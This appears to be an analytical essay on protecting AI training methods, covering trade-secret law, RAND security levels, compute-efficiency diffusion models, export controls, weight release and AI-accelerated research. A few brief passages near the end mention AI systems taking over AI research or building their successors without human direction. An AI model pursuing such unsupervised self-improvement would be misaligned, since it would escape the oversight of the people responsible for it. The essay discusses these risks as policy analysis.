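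The simplest argument against trade-secret protection is that the developer sells its model's answers. Customers usually have no duty to keep those answers secret, and drawing conclusions from a product's behaviour looks like ordinary reverse engineering.

*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a case about insurance quotes, offers some support for the other side. Competitors had used a program to collect more than 40 million quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could argue that millions of systematic prompts extract something secret in the same way. It could also argue that using fake accounts, as Anthropic alleges Chinese developers did, is misrepresentation and therefore an improper means.

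Compulife's quotes came straight from its secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it. A model's answers reproduce neither its weights nor its training method, which weakens the comparison. Using improper means to get information does not make that information a trade secret, so a court would have to find that the ability a student model picks up is itself secret information.

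A contract claim is simpler. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A developer that accepts such terms and then trains a competing model on the output has probably broken its agreement. But the terms do not bind someone who buys another customer's saved conversations, and a judgment against a company in China may be hard to enforce. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act also provides for sanctions only for theft of trade secrets, not for ordinary breaches of contract.

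### RAND's security levels

The law cannot make a competitor forget a method, so its owner has good reason to prevent a leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company could do this. The researchers, who work at RAND, an American research organisation, consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They use "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including methods of selecting data but not model weights or raw datasets.

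Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

| Property | Harder to protect | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A formula that one person can memorise | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | A small research team holds it |
| Medium | Copies in code, slides, messages and people's memories | One copy in a controlled place |
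| Observability | Users can notice it, as with reasoning models | A training trick that leaves no visible sign |

An insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the transformer's attention mechanism as an idea that was enormously valuable but small enough to leak in a casual conversation. Model weights are easier to protect from leaks because they are large files that a company can keep on a few secure servers. An insight may also exist in several forms, so locking up the code does little if the engineers discuss the idea at a conference.

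The RAND team defines five levels of security. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and the matching protections for model weights from an earlier RAND framework.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need the information, exit procedures for departing staff |
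| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal sensitivity labels, separate compartments, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Two-person access to the most sensitive work, no wireless internet in secure facilities, limits on remote work and travel |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Completely isolated facilities, security clearances, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

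The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which are close to normal good practice. These measures would also help a company show in court that it tried to keep its methods secret. Even the third level resembles what defence contractors already do, though staff would notice the restrictions. The Ding verdict suggests that the law requires far less than the top levels.

The main principle is compartmentalisation, a stricter version of how AI companies already divide information. At level 2, companies can do this informally by telling only the teams that need to know. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a spy on the staff should reach only one. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

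Such a rule could greatly hinder research. Zhipu needed someone who understood both latent attention and the Muon optimiser to find a way to combine them. If attention and optimisers had been in separate top-level compartments, nobody could have worked on both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that this is a particular problem in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, and advise companies to take this into account when organising their work.

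A level 5 researcher could work on protected methods only at approved sites and would face travel restrictions. The rules would allow no exceptions, even when an important system broke down. Level 4 already requires reviews of publications and social media posts, makes staff report certain relationships, and bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. A company with these rules might lose researchers to competitors without them, and California law would let those researchers leave.

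The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, though most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be costly. Specialists with intelligence backgrounds tended to consider shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

Four of the 20 experts on the panel specialised in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. They were well placed to judge which defences would work, but less well placed to judge how many discoveries a laboratory would lose by adopting them.

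Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level for any particular company or insight, but they warn that the isolated facilities and staff vetting needed for level 5 can take years to set up, possibly with government help. A method that stays valuable for three months cannot justify that effort by itself. A company would need to expect a steady supply of important secrets and start building before it knew what most of them were.

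## What secrecy can do to slow the spread of capabilities

Better security might keep a training method secret for longer, but competitors also need chips to use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how quickly an ability spreads as training gets cheaper. With a few numbers added, the model gives a rough estimate of how much a secret can slow a competitor down.

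### The access effect and the performance effect

The model turns money into performance in two steps:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training, fₕ converts it into arithmetic operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better methods improve fₐ. Together they can lower costs quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

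Cheaper training lets more people afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets the same budget buy a better model (the performance effect). Both terms come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which used them for savings in data.

Suppose that an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach with today's methods, and that three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the table, methods become three times as efficient each year, about the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for language models between 2012 and 2023.

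| Time | Compute needed for the ability | Developers who can reach it | Largest developer's budget, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | Largest only | 10²⁶ |
| After 2.1 years | 10²⁵ | Largest and middle | 10²⁷ |
| After 4.2 years | 10²⁴ | All three | 10²⁸ |

The ability reaches everyone, but the largest developer keeps its hundredfold advantage and will usually be the first to find the next ability, whether useful or dangerous. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a specialised biological model could be dangerous without being large, since the first AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, at least a thousand times less than GPT-3.

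Smaller developers catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps. But where developers compete directly, as in financial trading, even a tiny lead can be very profitable.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns new methods immediately, and that developers can use only AI models they trained themselves. They then drop all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others have. They also increasingly keep their methods secret, and some release their weights, which saves others the cost of training.

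Growing budgets help explain why open developers are only months behind the frontier rather than years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If the middle developer's compute also grew that fast, more compute and better methods would together give it a 15-fold gain each year. It would then reach the ability in about ten months instead of 2.1 years, although the largest developer would have advanced further by then.

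### Converting a delay into compute

If methods improve g-fold a year, a developer whose methods are t years out of date needs gᵗ times as much compute to get the same result. At threefold a year, a developer four months behind needs 3^(1/3), or about 1.4, times as much. Estimates of g vary widely, so the table also includes 1.57, the rate from Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, and 10, Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, which includes post-training.

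| Yearly improvement in methods | Extra compute if four months behind | Extra compute if one year behind | Time for required compute to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 1.16-fold | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.44-fold | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.15-fold | 10-fold | 2 years |

These figures assume that the competitor misses all progress made during the delay. A single company's secrets would have a smaller effect. If others published half the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a four-month delay in learning the rest would leave a competitor behind by a factor of only 1.2 at the middle rate.

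Secrecy matters most between developers with similar amounts of compute. The middle developer in the example needs 25 months to reach the ability because it has fewer chips. If it also learned every new method four months late, it would need 29 months, and the smallest developer would need 54 months instead of 50. But for a competitor with as many chips as the leader, those four months would be the entire delay.

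The biggest weakness of this calculation is that it assumes smooth progress, when a few advances are far larger than the rest. OpenAI's reasoning method brought a roughly tenfold gain, so it was worth far more than a factor of 1.4 until other companies copied it.

Some methods may do what no amount of extra compute could. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that developers would run out of text to train on, and that even much more compute would not then produce a better model without new methods. If one company found the only method that solved such a problem, its competitors would be stuck until they found it too. The 1.4-fold figure therefore applies to an ordinary four months and is little help in judging the secrets that would matter most.

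### Whether know-how can make up for fewer chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether a developer could keep up with a competitor that has ten times as much compute. Know-how closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute.

The smaller developer could try to invent better methods. A shortage of chips gives it a reason to save compute, and it may be more willing to try a risky idea because it has less to lose from a failed run than a leading company does. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO show that such developers can do excellent research. But larger companies can run more experiments and benefit more from methods whose gains grow with scale. They also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000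 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs.

Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That is reasonable evidence that large companies lead in invention, though a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out many of the smaller improvements from DeepSeek and others.

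Copying a leading company's methods would be cheaper than inventing new ones, but large companies also learn from open developers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Epoch AI cites an economics paper in which a 10% increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, but an effect this small gives little reason to expect copying to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

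Training on the leader's outputs is the only one of the three approaches that Epoch AI expects to help the smaller developer much more than the larger one. But a threefold saving, for example, would still leave a 3.3-fold gap. Copying all of the leader's methods would not close that gap, because it would only make the two developers equally efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the smaller developer's methods would have to be about 13 months ahead of the leader's to close it.

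Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It does not rule this out, especially if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and it describes its evidence as limited. Mertens and colleagues similarly argue in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. They probably overestimated compute's share, but Epoch AI's argument about a tenfold disadvantage doesn't depend on their estimate.

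A developer can also succeed without matching the frontier. Some Chinese companies may prefer to offer slightly weaker models at much lower prices. Their models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models. For these companies, a secret that makes small models cheaper could be more valuable than one that improves the largest.

### Guarding methods

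These arguments support different policies, because each policy delays a different group.

| Policy | Whom it mainly delays | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding methods | Competitors with similar compute | Leaks and independent discovery |
| Controlling chips | Developers that need more compute | Smuggling, cloud rental and home-made chips |
| Withholding weights | People who could run a model but not train it | Another developer releasing a similar model |
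| Preparing society | Nobody, since it aims to reduce the harm | Abilities that favour attackers |

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case for guarding methods. He estimated that American export controls might triple the cost of compute for Chinese companies, and complained that American laboratories were leaking secrets worth just as much. He thought laboratories could protect these secrets because only a few dozen people at a laboratory need the full details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms also keep valuable secrets that an employee could explain in an hour.

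He accepted that strict security might slow research by 10%. A company would be reluctant to accept this if its competitors didn't, but he argued that the country would be better off keeping 90% of the progress as a national lead than keeping none of it. He also wanted a lead of one or two years over China, because one or two months would leave no time to make very powerful AI safe.

That comparison assumes that China would get everything without security and nothing with it. But Chinese developers also do their own research. If they worked at full speed while the American companies worked at 90%, the Americans would lose 1.2 months of their lead each year. If security added four months to the lead, that gain would be gone after 40 months. The gain would last longer if Chinese developers mostly copied, because slower American research would then slow them down too.

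*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was much less optimistic about keeping secrets. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean counts a theft as successful if the attacker gets one kilobyte, roughly 170 words, of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. A frontier model's weights are about two terabytes, two billion times as large. (Dean puts the ratio at about a million, which doesn't match these figures.) An attacker might only need to bribe an office cleaner with $5,000.

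Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to its methods, and assumed that 0.5% of them were passing information to the other side, roughly the rate of spying on the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, there would almost certainly be at least one among 1,000. The chance of at least one would be 63% among 200 employees and 39% among 100.

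In Dean's scenario, the company limits access to its secrets to about 100 people by the end of 2027, but only because AI systems are doing much of the research. Even then, they are not safe from a determined foreign government until 2028. The forecast is built on guesses, but it shows why it is so hard to guard methods from a foreign state while hundreds of people need to know them.

### Controlling chips

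Export controls restrict hardware, which can't be passed on in conversation the way a method can. If methods become three times as efficient each year, controls that triple the cost of compute have about the same effect as keeping every new method secret for a year, and the effect lasts as long as the controls work. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese AI will narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because of these controls. It is less certain about later years, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud, or eventually make enough of their own.

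Chip controls and secrecy also reinforce each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Governments can also monitor large clusters of chips without restricting who may buy them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. This would at first cover the training runs most likely to produce a new dangerous ability, but as methods improved, smaller runs could produce it too. In the earlier example, a rule that applied only to runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the ability today but miss it a few months later. A lower threshold would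 work for longer but would also cover many harmless runs.

### Withholding weights and preparing for the spread

When a company releases a model's weights, it removes most of the delay caused by the cost of training. The smallest developer in the example would get the ability on the day of release instead of 4.2 years later, if it had enough hardware to run the model. Nobody can take the weights back, so Pilz and colleagues would prefer that developers give them only to responsible researchers.

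A released model can also become more capable later. Many post-training methods are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams that couldn't train a model from scratch could use them to improve public ones. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider how future methods could improve the model, as well as what it can do today.

Withholding a model slows the spread of its capabilities only until someone else releases a similar one. Several companies now release strong open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, so one company acting alone can cause only a short delay. A longer delay would require agreement among most of the capable developers, including those in China.

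Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. They describe a "critical period" between a leading company discovering such an ability and malicious users gaining it. In that time, developers could test their models for dangers and share the results with governments. A company could also use its best model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

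This works less well in biology. Even with a very good model of proteins, defenders might not find a treatment for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker needs besides information, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think governments may have to restrict the development of an ability in advance if it strongly favours attackers and no such control works.

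Current lags of roughly three to seven months give defenders time to fix many software flaws, but a legislature would struggle to pass a law in that time. A secret that extended the lag by four months could therefore be valuable in cyber security but nearly useless for a problem that takes years to solve.

### The case for publishing

Secrecy keeps information from safety researchers as well as competitors. Buck and Anders think outsiders most need to know how companies train models to behave well, what problems arise, and how the companies deal with them. Very little is public about how frontier companies shape a model's character. Buck and Anders do not think any publicly known architectural change since the first GPT has been important for understanding this kind of problem.

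A company could therefore publish much of its safety work and keep its efficiency tricks secret. But some research matters for both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning made models much more capable and also changed how researchers could monitor them, so a full description would have helped both competitors and safety researchers. A company can also share such information with a government without publishing it. California's SB-53 already requires developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

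Publication also helps competition. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models protect users' privacy, benefit from public scrutiny, and let outside developers improve Meta's work. Epoch AI reports that Meta has since moved towards closed models. These benefits may therefore not always have been enough for the company that paid for the training. Mertens and colleagues expect private efficiency gains to bring extra profits to the companies that own them. They also point out that when such gains make existing abilities cheaper, malicious users can afford those abilities too.

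Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether wider access to general improvements is good for society, and take no position. But the evidence on how methods spread supports publishing in many cases. Secrecy usually delays a capable competitor by months, while outside researchers may never learn what that competitor works out for itself. The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods that make a particular dangerous ability much cheaper to develop, and weakest for those that mainly make models safer.

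### AI systems that speed up research

All these calculations assume that methods improve at the same rate for everyone. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that this could change if AI systems became good at research, because the companies with the best models and the most chips could use them to improve their own efficiency.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures so far. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

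Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a whole process can gain when only one part gets faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part that got faster used to take, and s is how many times as fast that part is now. If writing code used to take 40% of a research project and is now eight times as fast, the whole project is only 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments.

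In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Public rankings in March did not yet show a large gap between closed and open models, though later rankings could. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If that percentage refers to the chess-style ratings in the same report, the lead is about 50 points, and voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time.

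AI-assisted research could quickly lengthen the knowledge lag if the leader alone had it. Suppose a company's own models double the speed of its research, while a competitor four months behind continues at the old pace. In a year, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the competitor makes one. The competitor is then 16 months behind, and the leader's advantage from methods has grown from 1.4-fold to 4.3-fold.

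The competitor would fall behind more slowly if the leader sold it access to the same models, but a leader that is far enough ahead might not sell it. Buck and Anders mention Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had not released and did not plan to release when they wrote. Anthropic published test results a month after it began using the model internally, so outsiders knew roughly what it could do even though they couldn't use it.

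Withholding a model also lengthens the capability lag. Competitors can't train on its answers (distillation), and if the company keeps the results secret too, they don't learn that a new method works. If distillation saves a competitor a factor of three, and methods and compute together yield a 15-fold gain each year, losing distillation would add about five months to the lag. The competitor would also have to do more of its own research, with fewer hints about where to look.

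According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient under human direction, or AI systems could eventually build their successors without people. Anthropic thinks it is currently on the second path. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in December 2025 that such self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. Companies would then have to share that information when keeping it secret was most valuable to them.

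Anthropic wants a way for several laboratories in different countries to slow down together, with checks that each one is doing so. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic made this proposal while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company argues that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. The March rankings support this, since Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other. A company with a secret two-year lead could pause alone without losing it, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had paused.
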